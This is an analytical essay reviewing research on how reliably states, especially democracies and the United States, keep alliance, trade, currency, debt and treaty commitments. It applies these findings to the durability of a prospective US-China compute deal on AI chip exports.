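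When Leeds, Long and Mitchell compared each state's conduct with the terms of its treaty, the estimated share of promises kept rose to about 75%. Brett Ashley Leeds then studied the broken promises in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), using wars from 1816 to 1944. Leeds expected most violations to come from states that would lose little by breaking their word and from states whose situation had changed since they signed, and the evidence supported this. Democracies were less likely than other states to violate their treaties, while major powers and states whose power or political institutions had changed were more likely to. The United States is both a democracy and a major power, so one finding suggests it is less likely to violate its treaties and the other suggests it is more likely to.

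A year later, Gartzke and Gleditsch reached the opposite conclusion about democracies by looking at whether states intervened on an ally's side. Both results can be true if democracies sign narrower treaties. The table illustrates this with invented numbers, on the assumption that states help only when their treaty requires it.

| | Democracies | Autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| Wars involving an ally | 100 | 100 |
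| Wars in which the treaty required help | 40 | 80 |
| Wars in which the state helped | 34 | 56 |
| Help given, as a share of all wars | 34% | 56% |
| Help given, as a share of wars in which it was required | 85% | 70% |

In this example democracies intervene less often and break fewer promises. Which result matters more depends on the partner's situation. A government under attack wants help whether or not the treaty requires it, so it may care more about how often allies intervene. For an arms agreement or a compute deal, which spells out what each side must do, compliance with the terms is the better measure. The studies also covered different alliances and conflicts, so narrow treaties probably don't explain the whole disagreement.

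The 75% figure has not held up well either. In *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (2018), Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann updated the data and extended them to 2003, and the overall rate fell to 50%. States had honored 66% of their commitments before 1945 but only 22% afterward. This makes Leeds's finding harder to apply to the United States today, since it came from the earlier period, before the country had signed most of its alliances.

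The postwar figure probably exaggerates how unreliable alliances have become. Enemies prefer to attack states whose allies they expect to stay out of the war, so the alliances that are tested are disproportionately weak, and a strong alliance may never appear in the data. NATO's members have invoked their mutual defense clause only once, after the attacks of September 11, 2001. A compute deal would be different, because the United States would have to keep supplying chips whether or not anyone doubted its commitment.

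### What happens when a leader's supporters change

None of these studies looks directly at elections, although the usual worry about democratic promises is that a new government will drop them. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009) collected data to study this in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*. They reasoned that a new leader is most likely to abandon an agreement when that leader depends on different social groups than the predecessor did (a change of supporting coalition).

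Researchers code this by asking, for each change of leader, where the new leader's support comes from. In democracies they rely mainly on party. The supporting coalition stayed the same when George H. W. Bush succeeded Ronald Reagan, a fellow Republican, in 1989, but changed when Bill Clinton, a Democrat, replaced Bush in 1993. Coalition governments are harder to classify, because a party may have shared power before its leader became head of government. When Olaf Scholz replaced Angela Merkel as German chancellor in 2021, Michaela Mattes expected little change because Scholz's Social Democrats had already been part of Merkel's government.

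Researchers judge change in autocracies by other clues, such as whether the new ruler comes from the same ruling party, military faction or family as the old one. A handover within a ruling party normally doesn't count as a change, but a coup by a rival faction does.

One drawback of the coding is that it treats every change as equally large. Kennedy's victory in 1960 and Trump's in 2016 count the same, although the parties had moved much further apart by 2016. The coding can also miss important shifts. Mikhail Gorbachev transformed Soviet foreign policy, but he rose through the same Communist Party as his predecessor.

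Leeds and colleagues applied the measure to alliances between two states from 1919 to 2001 to test whether it predicted a member ending the alliance before its scheduled date. A change of supporting coalition made early termination more likely in autocracies but had no effect in democracies. This is probably the best statistical evidence against the view that democratic elections make promises fragile, because promises should be most at risk when the supporting coalition changes.

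Still, a democracy that copes better with each change may have to cope with more of them. Imagine that a democracy's supporting coalition changes three times in 25 years, with a 10% chance each time that the new government drops an agreement. The chance that the agreement ends at one of those changes is

$$1 - 0.9^3 \approx 27\%$$

An autocracy whose coalition changes once in the same period, with a 30% chance of ending the agreement, is hardly worse. A partner needs to know both how often power changes hands and how much each change matters. If the 2009 result is right and a change of power in a democracy has close to zero effect, democracies' more frequent changes do little harm, but if the effect is merely small, those changes could cancel much of the democratic advantage.

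*Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (Leeds and Mattes, 2022) extended the research to alliances, votes in the UN General Assembly, economic sanctions and trade. The book examines changes of leader worldwide from 1918 to 2018, according to Rice University's summary, *Democracies have more consistent foreign policy than nondemocracies*. Mattes says in the interview *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed* (2023) that she and Leeds chose policies that differ in how much they divide society, how far leaders control them, and how binding they are in international law. For example, a leader can usually decide how to vote at the United Nations, while an alliance often needs the legislature's approval.

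Policy was more likely to change in all four areas when a leader with different supporters took over, though the finding on sanctions comes with a qualification. After such a change, democracies were steadier than autocracies in alliances, UN voting and sanctions, but not in trade, where both became more likely to change policy. Leeds and Mattes conclude that democracies are at least as steady as other states overall, and often steadier.

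The trade result matters for a compute deal because chip sales are trade and create winners and losers at home. Mattes points out that trade attracts a lot of public attention and has clear groups on each side, whereas few voters care how their government votes at the United Nations. If chip exports became that divisive, the evidence from alliances would be too optimistic. The deal might be easier to preserve if voters continued to pay little attention, though a president who wanted to end it would also face less opposition.

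When the data included American cases, changes in leaders' supporting coalitions seemed to have little effect on when sanctions ended. The effect appeared only when Leeds and Mattes removed the United States, which Mattes calls a very stable sanctioner. That stability helps the United States make threats, because a target can't simply wait for the next president, but it gives little reason to expect a promise to relax restrictions to last.

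One of the two reasons Leeds and Mattes give for why democracies should be steadier is that legislatures, courts and officials can obstruct a leader. Mattes cites the Philippines, where President Rodrigo Duterte announced a move away from the United States and toward China, but the US alliance, which was deeply rooted in the bureaucracy, survived. When South Africa's government tried to leave the International Criminal Court, a domestic court ruled that it needed parliament's approval, and the country is still a member.

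The other reason is that leaders who need many supporters tend to share some of them with their predecessors. If two successive leaders each drew their supporters at random from the population, about half of the second leader's supporters would also have backed the first where a leader needs 50% of voters, compared with one in twenty where 5% of the population is enough. Real coalitions aren't random, and the overlap is presumably smaller when power passes between parties. But a democratic leader will usually still need some voters who supported the previous government, and they may not want its foreign policy overturned.

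### Democracies may keep more promises because they make safer ones

States choose which agreements to sign, so a good record of keeping agreements can have two explanations. The agreements may constrain the state, making it do things it would otherwise have avoided. Or the record may reflect a selection effect, in which the state signed only agreements it already expected to want to keep.

Screening can produce an impressive record even if no agreement ever constrains anyone. Let signing an agreement be worth 1 to a government, and let $q$ be the chance that the government will later want to break it. If that happens, assume it breaks the agreement regardless of the political penalty $A$. The government gains by signing only if

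$$qA < 1$$

An elected leader facing a penalty of 6 will sign only if the chance of a breach is below 17%, while an autocrat facing a penalty of 2 will sign if it is below 50%. If the chance of a breach is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the possible agreements, the elected leader will break about 8% of the agreements they sign and the autocrat about 25%. This difference arises entirely because the elected leader signs only the safer agreements, not because the penalty makes them keep promises they want to break. They also sign only a third as many agreements as the autocrat.

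Chiba and colleagues looked for this caution in treaty texts. They examined 536 alliances formed between 1815 and 2003 and calculated the share of each alliance's founding members that were democracies, usually defined as states with a Polity score of at least +6. About half of the alliances had no democratic founders, and 16% had only democratic ones.

Governments can make an alliance safer by promising less. In 32% of the alliances, members promised only to consult each other in a crisis, without committing to fight or stay neutral. Britain and France made such an agreement in 1912. Their military staffs could plan together, but either government could stay out of a war without breaking its word. Alliances with a larger share of democracies among their founders were more likely to require only consultation.

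A government can also promise to fight but limit the circumstances, as the United States did in Southeast Asia. Of the 260 alliances with a duty to defend another member, 45% limited that duty, such as to a particular enemy or region. Such limits were also more common among democracies. Both patterns remained after Chiba and colleagues allowed for the number of members and how similar their interests were, and when they left out NATO, alliances from the Cold War or all alliances that included the United States.

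The evidence is a little less clear for agreements between a democracy and an autocracy. When Chiba and colleagues compared alliances that had any democratic founder with those that had none, the preference for consultation remained, but the evidence for limits on defense promises was weaker. If the United States brings the same caution to a compute deal, it may offer to discuss export licenses instead of promising to grant them, or add broad exceptions for national security. American officials could then comply with the agreement even if China received few chips.

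Chiba and colleagues also explain why leaders might write careful treaties even though they will probably have left office by the time the promises must be kept. A democratic leader usually needs legislators to approve a treaty, and many of those legislators hope to govern later, so they have reason to resist a promise that could embarrass them. A president who makes a political commitment alone avoids this scrutiny.

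For the partner, screening may be as useful as constraint. If other governments know that a democracy suffers for breaking its word, they can take its signature as evidence that it expects to comply. Chiba and colleagues argue that agreements are a better signal of intentions when they come from states that others believe to be constrained. But screening depends on how well a government can foresee its own interests. Because AI is changing quickly, a government that signed in good faith in 2027 could want something quite different by 2029, and only constraint would then protect its partner.

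In *Democratic Reliability, Precommitment of Successor Governments, and the Choice of Alliance Commitment* (2012), Mattes gives a different account of what leaders want from a treaty. As Chiba and colleagues describe the argument, a leader who favors cooperation and expects to lose power to an opponent with different views may prefer a strong commitment, because a successor will find it harder to break. This motive would favor strong promises, whereas uncertainty about the country's future interests would favor weak ones.

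A president who wanted a compute deal to outlast the 2028 election would have good reason to make it as binding as possible, while legislators who might have to defend it later would want exceptions. The treaty data suggest that democracies are usually cautious about binding themselves. But the data average over many governments that had no particular reason to fear their successors, so they may understate how binding a deal a worried president would seek.

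### Peaceful neighborhoods

Mark Nieman and Doug Gibler think researchers have credited democracy with the effects of geography. In a summary of their article in *The Journal of Politics*, they note that democracies are concentrated in regions such as Western Europe, where states have settled most of their violent disputes. States there rarely call on their allies, so alliances are rarely broken. Autocracies more often live beside enemies with claims on their territory. Peace may even lead to democracy, since a state that doesn't fear invasion can spend less on its army and has less need to concentrate power.

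A study that ignores location can find a large democratic advantage where none exists. Suppose all states, whatever their form of government, break 5% of their commitments in peaceful regions and 40% in dangerous ones. Democracies with 80% of their commitments in peaceful regions would break 12% overall, while autocracies with 30% of theirs in peaceful regions would break about 30%. Nieman and Gibler report that once they account for the strategic environment, democracies are about as reliable as other states.

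Their argument is strongest against studies of how long alliances last, because an alliance that nobody needs can survive for decades. It is weaker against Leeds's wartime study, which includes only alliances tested by war. Even in that study, some wars were far more dangerous to join than others, and democracies may have faced easier choices. Controlling for peace can also overcorrect. If democracy helps make a region peaceful, removing the effect of peace also removes part of the effect of democracy.

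Democratic France abandoned its democratic ally Czechoslovakia in 1938. Nieman and Gibler see a similar fear of abandonment in Eastern Europe after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. President Biden promised to defend every inch of NATO territory, but Poland still raised its military budget by 60% and asked the United States to station nuclear weapons there. The Polish government wanted something more tangible than a promise. Chinese officials would have even more reason to want this, because a deal between rivals is made in the kind of dangerous setting where Nieman and Gibler expect all states, democratic or not, to break their word.

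### The United States since 2017

Leeds and Mattes published their findings after a period when American policy had seemed very unsteady. During Trump's first term, the United States left the Paris climate agreement, the nuclear deal with Iran and the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed its members to fly over one another's territory to observe military activity. It also abandoned the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement it had signed but not ratified. Leeds said in 2022 that Trump's changes and Britain's departure from the European Union might be exceptions to the historical pattern.

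Mattes argued the following year that even Trump's first term fitted the pattern better than most people thought. The United States stayed in NATO, which Congress overwhelmingly supported, and Congress prevented Trump from lifting sanctions on Russia. The largest changes were arguably in trade, where democracies had already been less steady. Biden kept much of Trump's policy toward China, including the trade war. Mattes attributed this continuity partly to both parties' wish to win blue-collar voters.

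That defense works better for some outcomes than for others. Studies that record only when alliances end would not detect members losing confidence in an alliance that still exists. The United States is still a member of NATO, but Trump said during the 2024 campaign that he would not protect allies that spent too little on defense, and European confidence in American protection fell sharply after he returned to office.

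The statistics are also a weak test of whether the United States has become an exception. Its supporting coalition, measured by party, changed only eleven times between 1918 and 2018. Only one of those changes, from Obama to Trump, came in the present period, and the data end before the changes of 2021 and 2025. Even if American policy had become as unsteady as a typical autocracy's, one country would barely change an average taken over a century and most of the world's democracies.

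The reasons Leeds and Mattes give for democratic steadiness are a better guide to the present than the average is, and both have weakened in the United States. Mattes worries that polarization leaves few voters in the center to pull leaders toward moderate policies. In the earlier calculation, if almost nobody switches parties, a new president may share hardly any supporters with the last one. Mattes is especially worried when politicians want to undo what the other side has done whether or not their own supporters benefit. The second reason was that other institutions can obstruct the leader, and V-Dem's ratings for the United States fell most in that area and closely related ones. It is therefore reasonable to expect Washington to be less steady than the average democracy has been, although no study has yet measured how much less.

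Mattes predicted in 2023 that whoever won the next election would largely continue existing trade policy. Instead, Trump raised tariffs on imports from almost every country in 2025. Canada and Mexico were among the first targets, even though he had negotiated a new trade agreement with them in his first term. Much the same groups of voters supported him when he made that agreement and when he threatened it, so a change of supporting coalition cannot explain the reversal.

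## Statistical studies of currency, trade and debt commitments

Chip relief would be a promise about trade, the one area in which Leeds and Mattes found democracies no steadier than other states after a change of power. Other economic promises resemble it more than alliances do. For example, a government that has promised to let its citizens buy foreign currency to pay foreign suppliers has to keep that promise every working day. If it doesn't, importers lose money, much as American chipmakers would without export licenses.

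### Article VIII of the IMF treaty

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments that run short of foreign currency. Under Article VIII of its founding treaty, a government promises not to restrict payments for current transactions such as imports, shipping and interest. If a local company owes a foreign supplier a million dollars, the government must let the company obtain the dollars. The government may still control movements of capital, such as residents' investments abroad. A government low on foreign currency will still be tempted to ration it.

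Countries can join the IMF without making this promise. In *International Law and State Behavior*, Simmons (2000) estimates that a new member had a 25% chance of accepting Article VIII within five years and a 50% chance within 31 years. A government can never formally withdraw its acceptance, but it can break the promise. The IMF sometimes approves temporary restrictions and rarely punishes unapproved ones, partly because members who vote for a penalty may fear facing one later.

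Simmons used the IMF's yearly records from 1967 to 1997. Of the countries that had accepted the obligation not to restrict payments, 38 had a perfect record, including the United States. The Dominican Republic restricted payments in all 31 years, Britain in five and France in four. China had only just accepted and was among the recent signatories that still had restrictions in place, but its record was too short to show much.

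The American record is less impressive than it looks. Foreigners readily accept dollars, so the United States has seldom had reason to ration foreign currency. It had also promised to exchange foreign governments' dollars for gold, and the postwar currency system rested on that promise. President Nixon dropped it in 1971, when it had become expensive to keep.

### Elections and the rule of law

Simmons compared the signatories' conduct from 1982 to 1995 to find out which ones broke the promise, allowing for economic pressures such as payments deficits and unstable export prices. With other factors held constant, democracy made practically no difference. But moving from 2.3 to 5.7 on a six-point scale for the rule of law, or from one standard deviation below the average to one above, cut the probability of a violation by 45 percentage points.

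This fits poorly with the theory that voters make promises credible. Simmons argues that investors and traders impose most of the punishment, by taking their business elsewhere. They care whether a country's rules are predictable, and a government with a reputation for stable law has more to lose by breaking them. Voters may not share this concern, especially in a crisis when rationing dollars looks like a way to protect jobs.

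Kiesow Cortez, in *Domestic Institutions and the Political Economy of International Agreements*, cites Simmons's study as evidence that democracies comply less. That goes further than the study's main estimate, which is close to zero, although Simmons had found a negative relationship between democracy and compliance in earlier work on countries that joined the IMF by 1980. In the research on environmental agreements that Kiesow Cortez reviews, democracies make stronger commitments, but it is harder to show that they achieve better environmental results.

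A political-risk firm produces the rule-of-law scale for investors, and a low score partly reflects the danger that new leaders will reject their predecessors' obligations. The scale therefore already includes some of what it is supposed to explain. Even so, the finding suggests that V-Dem's lower ratings for the rule of law in the United States should reduce confidence in a compute deal more than its steadier ratings for elections should increase it.

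Simmons also found that countries with more capable bureaucracies broke the promise more often, by 38 points for a similar move up the scale. Rationing currency and blocking chip exports both require officials who can examine applications and refuse them. A country that keeps its payments open for years may let that capacity decline, but the United States would probably keep its licensing offices because it would still want to control sales to other countries.

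Governments were also much more likely to violate Article VIII when other signatories in their region were doing so. Simmons suggests that investors learn little about a government from a violation its neighbors are also committing, and can't easily punish them all. By the same reasoning, an American breach would damage the US's reputation less if other chip-exporting countries had also cut off China.

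### Whether the promise changed what governments did

Countries restricted payments in 26% of the years in the data if they had accepted Article VIII and in 76% if they had not. Much of this gap comes from economic differences between the two groups. When Simmons allowed for these, a country that had recently restricted payments had a 69% chance of restricting them if it had accepted the article and an 87% chance if it hadn't. This 18-point effect peaked at about 27 points two years after a country lifted its restrictions. After five years it was only about 2 points, because by then few countries went back to restrictions, whether or not they had accepted the article.

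Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, argued that these estimates were still too high because of a selection effect. The IMF generally urged countries to accept Article VIII only after they had removed most or all of their restrictions. Among future signatories, the share restricting payments dropped from 70% to 31% roughly four years before they signed, and from then until signing they behaved much like countries that had already made the commitment.

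Statistical controls can deal with differences that researchers measure, such as economic growth. They can't deal with a government's private enthusiasm for open markets, which could make it both more likely to sign and less likely to restrict payments. Von Stein's solution was to model the two decisions together. In simplified form, a country signs if

$$a + u > 0$$

and restricts payments if

$$b + v > 0$$

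where $a$ and $b$ stand for the influence of conditions that researchers can measure, and $u$ and $v$ for everything else. If governments with a high $u$ tend to have a low $v$, signatories will restrict payments less often even if signing changes nothing. On a scale from −1 to +1, von Stein estimated the correlation between $u$ and $v$ among signatories at −0.53, which is a strong selection effect.

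With this correction, the promise reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in a country's first year without them. It had almost no effect from the second year, when the standard method found its largest effect. Selection accounted for 31% to 95% of the standard estimate, depending on the year. Von Stein concluded that the promise would do little to keep a government compliant if the conditions that led it to sign changed.

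The exact figures concern one article of one treaty, and they depend on assumptions about how the unmeasured influences are distributed, which nobody can check directly. Still, the two studies disagree about a period that matters for a compute deal. If a deal lifted chip restrictions in early 2027, the restrictions would have been gone for about two years when the next president took office in January 2029. Simmons would put the effect of the promise near its peak then, while von Stein would put it near zero.

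As with alliances, screening can still inform a partner. In von Stein's account, the effort of joining kept out governments that did not mean to comply, since the IMF could watch a country manage without restrictions before inviting it to sign. In a compute deal, the United States would normally sign first and ease export controls afterward. A trial period of licensed sales before signing would give China some evidence, but only about the president then in office.

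### When a different government inherits the promise

An election can change the conditions under which a country signed an agreement. In *When Preferences and Commitments Collide*, Grieco, Gelpi and Warren (2009) point out that earlier statistical models of treaty compliance had left out changes in the government's political orientation. They found that such changes, whether to the left or right, affected how likely a country was to comply with commitments to integrate capital markets. This bears more directly on whether a successor president would keep a deal than the two earlier studies do, because they treat each country as the same actor throughout.

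A promise can still constrain a later government that breaks it more often than the government that made it. In a hypothetical case, a government like the one that signed would restrict payments in 20% of years without the promise and 10% with it, while a government of the opposite orientation would do so in 60% and 30%. The change of government triples the rate of violations, yet the promise still prevents half of the restrictions the new government would have imposed. That halving would matter to a scholar studying whether treaties constrain states, but a partner deciding whether to rely on this promise would worry about the 30% violation rate.

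Left and right usually have recognizable positions on capital controls. American opinion on chip sales to China does not divide as clearly along those lines, and a new president from the same party could change policy as much as one from the other party.

McGillivray and Smith (2004), in *The Impact of Leadership Turnover on Trading Relations Between States*, examined trade between pairs of countries before and after changes of leader. Trade fell after a change of leader in autocracies and other systems where leaders depend on a small winning coalition, but stayed about the same in democracies. Poor relations, which they defined as trade well below its historical level, were less common between two democracies than in other pairs. When relations were poor, a new leader in an autocracy tended to restore trade.

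The pattern fits their theory that governments punish individual leaders. But leaders of autocracies often fall in coups or uprisings, which can disrupt trade whatever foreign governments think of the successor. Stable trade is also weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because private firms do most of the trading and will keep trading under almost any president unless someone stops them.

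Total trade can also hide the loss of a single product. If AI chips made up 3% of the trade between two countries, a complete ban would lower the total by 3%, which could easily go unnoticed among ordinary yearly fluctuations. This may partly explain why McGillivray and Smith found democratic trade so steady while Leeds and Mattes, who looked at changes of supporting coalition, did not. The two studies also measured different events, since many new leaders rely on much the same supporters as their predecessors. Leeds and Mattes's result is more relevant to a compute deal.

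### The price of a government's word

Lenders put a price on credibility. Suppose a safe loan pays 3%, and a lender who expects a government to default with probability $d$ would then lose everything. A lender who cares only about the average return will ask for an interest rate $r$ such that

$$1 + r = \frac{1.03}{1-d}$$

A 10% chance of default raises the interest rate to about 14%, compared with about 4% for a 1% chance. Interest rates are therefore one of the few measures of credibility that reflect what people with money at stake believe.

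The classic case is England after the Glorious Revolution of 1688. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in 1989 that a state strong enough to protect property can also seize it. In Kiesow Cortez's summary, they credit the revolution with reducing this danger by strengthening Parliament against the Crown and making judges more independent. The government soon borrowed far more than before, and the rate on its long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to about 3% in the 1730s.

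In 2003, Kenneth Schultz and Weingast extended the argument to long international rivalries, including those between Britain and France and between the United States and the Soviet Union. They reasoned that representative government makes default politically dangerous, so democracies can borrow more, at lower rates, and sustain a rivalry for longer.

Later studies of developing countries found little evidence of this democratic advantage. Sebastián Saiegh reported in 2005 that democracies there paid no less interest than autocracies and were more likely to reschedule their debts. In 2007, Candace Archer, Glen Biglaiser and Karl DeRouen found that the type of government had little effect on the bond ratings of up to fifty developing countries. Inflation, growth, trade and past defaults mattered more. But governments that cannot sell bonds have no interest rate or rating to compare. In 2012,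 Saiegh, Emily Beaulieu and Gary Cox argued that democracies do have an advantage once access to credit is considered.

Even in the English case, credibility may have depended less on Parliament itself than on who controlled it. David Stasavage has argued that the government's credit was better under the Whigs, because their supporters included many of its lenders, and worse under the Tories, who relied more on landowners who paid the taxes. If so, the veto players protected the debt only while enough of them wanted it repaid. American chipmakers could defend a compute deal as the Whigs defended the debt, but they are far fewer than government bondholders, and they would be defending sales to a rival.

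### A promise to a rival

That rivalry is the main obstacle to applying any of these findings. When a government rations dollars, it frightens investors from many countries, who can punish it without coordinating. Stopping chip sales to a rival would hurt the chipmakers' shareholders but would not necessarily frighten anyone else. The market pressure that Simmons considers the main means of enforcing Article VIII would be mostly absent, so China would have to punish the US itself.

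Security concerns can also tempt a government to break a promise. The Article VIII studies model economic reasons for doing so, such as a payments deficit, but not the fear that keeping the promise will strengthen a military opponent. Their percentages can't be applied to a case where that fear might be the strongest motive, and would probably be too optimistic if they were.

Under Article VIII, when a government says that an emergency forces it to restrict payments, the IMF's Executive Board can also approve the restriction or decline to. This gives investors some help in telling a real emergency from an excuse. Such an arrangement would be hard to copy in a compute deal. The deal would almost certainly contain an exception for national security, and Washington would be unlikely to let anyone else decide when it applied.

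## How the legal form of a US agreement affects its survival

An American president can make an international promise in four legal forms, each of which leaves the next president with different obstacles to abandoning it. Most of the statistical studies treat all four as one kind of promise.

| Form | Who must consent | Who can end it | Effect on domestic law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | The president and two thirds of the senators voting | In practice the president alone, unless a statute forbids it | Some treaties become law directly, while others need an act of Congress |
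| Congressional-executive agreement | The president and majorities in both houses | Probably the president alone, though scholars disagree | Any law Congress passed to carry it out stays until Congress repeals it |
| Sole executive agreement | The president | Any later president | Usually none, since it cannot normally override a statute |
| Political commitment | The president | Any later president | None, so officials must use powers they already have |

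International law does not distinguish among the first three forms. Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (2019) notes that the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties counts any written agreement between states that is governed by international law as a treaty. So if form affects survival, the reason must lie in American law and politics.

The consent of both houses is often a weak requirement, because Congress usually authorizes a whole class of agreements in advance. Congress voted on the North American Free Trade Agreement after it was negotiated, but the legal scholar Oona Hathaway found only a handful of agreements approved that way. Many congressional-executive agreements therefore rest on old laws passed before the agreements were written, so they are weak evidence of what Congress would support today.

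### How presidents leave agreements

The Constitution sets out how to make a treaty but not how to end one. Nineteenth-century presidents usually involved Congress or the Senate when they ended a treaty. Twentieth-century presidents increasingly acted alone, and the Supreme Court had a chance to stop them in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979). President Carter had announced that he would end the defense treaty with Taiwan as part of recognizing the government in Beijing, and Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued.

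The Court ordered the case dismissed without deciding whether Carter could end the treaty with Taiwan by himself. Four justices thought the elected branches should settle such disputes. A fifth, Lewis Powell, thought the case premature because Congress as a body had not yet opposed the president. Later presidents have taken the dismissal as permission to leave treaties on their own. China has seen a president use this power to end a treaty that Beijing wanted gone.

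Congress has since tried to restrict the president's power to withdraw from particular treaties. A defense law of December 2023 forbids the president to leave NATO without the approval of two thirds of the senators voting or an act of Congress, and denies money for a withdrawal. Powell's objection would not apply to that law, because Congress has now taken a position. But no court has ruled on whether such a law is constitutional, and a president has already disregarded a weaker restriction. In 2019 Congress required 120 days' warning before any notice of withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty. The Trump administration gave notice in May 2020 without waiting, and the Justice Department later called the requirement unconstitutional.

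Even a binding ban on withdrawal would protect only part of a compute deal. Congress has delegated export licensing to the executive branch, so a president could ease most chip controls by changing regulations. The next president could tighten them the same way while the agreement remained formally in force. To prevent that, Congress would have to write the promised access into law or approve a treaty that courts would enforce directly. A deal that also capped American companies' AI training would probably need legislation anyway, since the president would have to restrict those companies at home.

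Presidents have sometimes changed private rights through agreements they made alone. The 1981 hostage accords with Iran required the United States to suspend its citizens' legal claims against that country. The Supreme Court upheld the suspension, partly because it saw signs that Congress accepted broad presidential action in this area. The precedent would offer a president only weak support for a compute deal, because in 2026 the Court described the decision as "exceedingly narrow".

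### How long treaties and executive agreements last

Scholars disagree about whether treaties or congressional-executive agreements are more reliable. Hathaway thinks a president can abandon a treaty more easily, and that Congress may never pass the laws needed to carry it out. Lisa Martin, who argued that involving legislatures makes promises more credible, thinks treaties are stronger. She reasons that a president who did not mean to keep an agreement would be less willing to spend the effort and political favors needed to get the votes of two thirds of the Senate.

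Nyarko studied this question using 7,966 agreements that appeared between 1982 and 2012 in *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's yearly list of agreements still in effect. Nyarko counted an agreement as ended when it disappeared from the list. The method, survival analysis, comes from medicine and is similar to the one used to estimate how long alliances last. It can include agreements that outlived the study, because each year they lasted adds information.

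Treaties lasted significantly longer, even after Nyarko allowed for the president, the subject, the partner country and how divided the branches of government were between parties. Nyarko estimates that an executive agreement made in 1982 had a 50% chance of breaking down by 2012, while a comparable treaty had a 15% chance. In an early draft, Nyarko attributed the difference to the political effort needed to win the Senate's consent, but the published article is more cautious about causes.

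If the risk is the same every year, the thirty-year figures imply yearly risks of

$$1 - 0.50^{1/30} \approx 2.3\% \quad\text{and}\quad 1 - 0.85^{1/30} \approx 0.5\%$$

for executive agreements and treaties. A compute deal signed in January 2027 as an executive agreement would then have a better than 95% chance of still being in force when the next president took office two years later. Almost nobody who follows American politics would be that confident.

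The estimate is so reassuring because most agreements are nothing like a compute deal. They deal with matters such as postal services, taxation, education and farm exports, and few presidential candidates have ever promised to tear up a postal agreement. Suppose 98 of every 100 agreements are routine, with a yearly risk of 2%, and the other two are contested, with a yearly risk of 17%. The average risk is

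$$0.98 \times 2\% + 0.02 \times 17\% = 2.3\%$$

which matches the estimate for executive agreements. Yet a government relying on one of the two contested agreements would have a 31% chance of losing it within two years. The risk to a contested agreement is also unlikely to be constant. Much of it may fall in the first months of a new administration, and a yearly average spreads that danger over the quiet years in between.

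The data also leave out political commitments, which do not appear in *Treaties in Force* because they are not legally binding. Nyarko's study therefore can't show how much less durable a deal would be in this form, the weakest of the four, even though a president who lacked support in Congress might well choose it.

### Whether a long life means a serious promise

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos raises a more basic objection in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019), which is that governments often intend an agreement to end. The United States made four food-aid agreements with Taiwan between the 1950s and 1967, each for a limited period. The two governments adjusted the goods and quantities each time, removing tobacco and tallow from some of the later agreements. Survival analysis would count each expiry as a failure, though the cooperation lasted for years.

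An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 40 of 100 executive agreements expire on schedule after both sides have kept every promise, and 15% of the other 60 break down. That makes 49 that have ended. Of 100 treaties with no expiry dates, 15 break down. The gap between 49% and 15% is almost exactly the one Nyarko found, although executive agreements in this example are no less reliable than treaties. Nyarko's controls for subject matter would remove some of this distortion, but the study does not control for intended duration.

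Koremenos supports the objection with a random sample of 234 agreements from around the world, 76 of which included the United States. Among these 76, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to have a fixed term. They were also more likely to cover matters whose future gains were hard to predict, such as trade in goods with unstable prices. On this view, governments choose a short term because conditions may change, and they often use executive agreements in such cases because these agreements are easy to replace.

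A fixed term can even make a promise more credible. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 aimed to raise prices by limiting each country's exports. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow and wanted flexibility. They could agree because the arrangement would expire and be renegotiated. By 1983, Brazil's share of the quota had fallen from 39.2% to 30.8%. Koremenos thinks a permanent agreement would have been impossible to negotiate, and that the United States would probably not have joined one. By contrast, countries may sign a permanent treaty because it requires little of them.

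Nyarko anticipated part of this criticism. Governments may set an expiry date because they doubt that the other side will keep its word for longer, in which case short agreements do reflect low reliability. The law professor Edward Swaine replies that nobody knows how often this is the reason, or which party had the doubts. Both explanations would apply to a compute deal, because neither government can predict what AI will be worth in five years and neither trusts the other very much.

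The expiry date is therefore important. An agreement that expired in December 2028 would limit what China could lose if the next president opposed it, but it would also end without that president having to break it. Under a longer agreement, the next president would have to choose openly between keeping it and ending it. Monitoring could help in either case because, as Koremenos notes, each side can respond in kind when it can see what the other is doing.

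In *Samsons or Methuselahs*, Swaine (2019) doubts that the State Department's list reveals much about governments' conduct, because it doesn't record why an agreement disappeared. The United States may have withdrawn, the partner may have withdrawn, or the two may have replaced the agreement with a better one. Agreements that a government violates can also stay on the list, as can "zombie pacts" that no longer matter to anyone.

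The US free trade agreement with South Korea, which Congress approved in 2011, removed tariffs on most trade between the two countries. It was still in force in 2025 when President Trump imposed new tariffs on South Korean goods. Judging the agreement by its survival would miss the change that mattered most to South Korean exporters.

Nyarko's results could still help a foreign government if presidents chose treaties to show they were serious. Swaine finds little evidence that they do. The Senate often insists on the treaty form to protect its own role, as it did with the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty, an agreement with the Soviet Union to limit nuclear weapons. When the United States offered nonbinding pledges to reduce its nuclear arsenal in the early 2000s, Russia demanded a binding agreement, but the demand for a treaty came from American senators. Foreign governments seem to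 request Senate approval only rarely. The Philippines did so for an agreement on American bases, though its own senate then rejected the deal.

China might therefore care more about whether a deal was binding, and whether Congress had changed the relevant laws, than about whether two thirds of the Senate had voted for it. China could still learn something from a bipartisan vote, for the reasons Martin gives, however long treaties last on average.

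### Nuclear agreements and polarization

Nuclear agreements are a closer comparison to a compute deal than postal or food-aid agreements, because they involve security and often a rival. Records cover 86 US nuclear agreements from 1948 to 2024, including arms control and promises to protect allies with nuclear weapons. They show that as polarization rose, the United States made fewer agreements, relied more on political commitments and less on formal treaties, and kept its existing agreements for less time.

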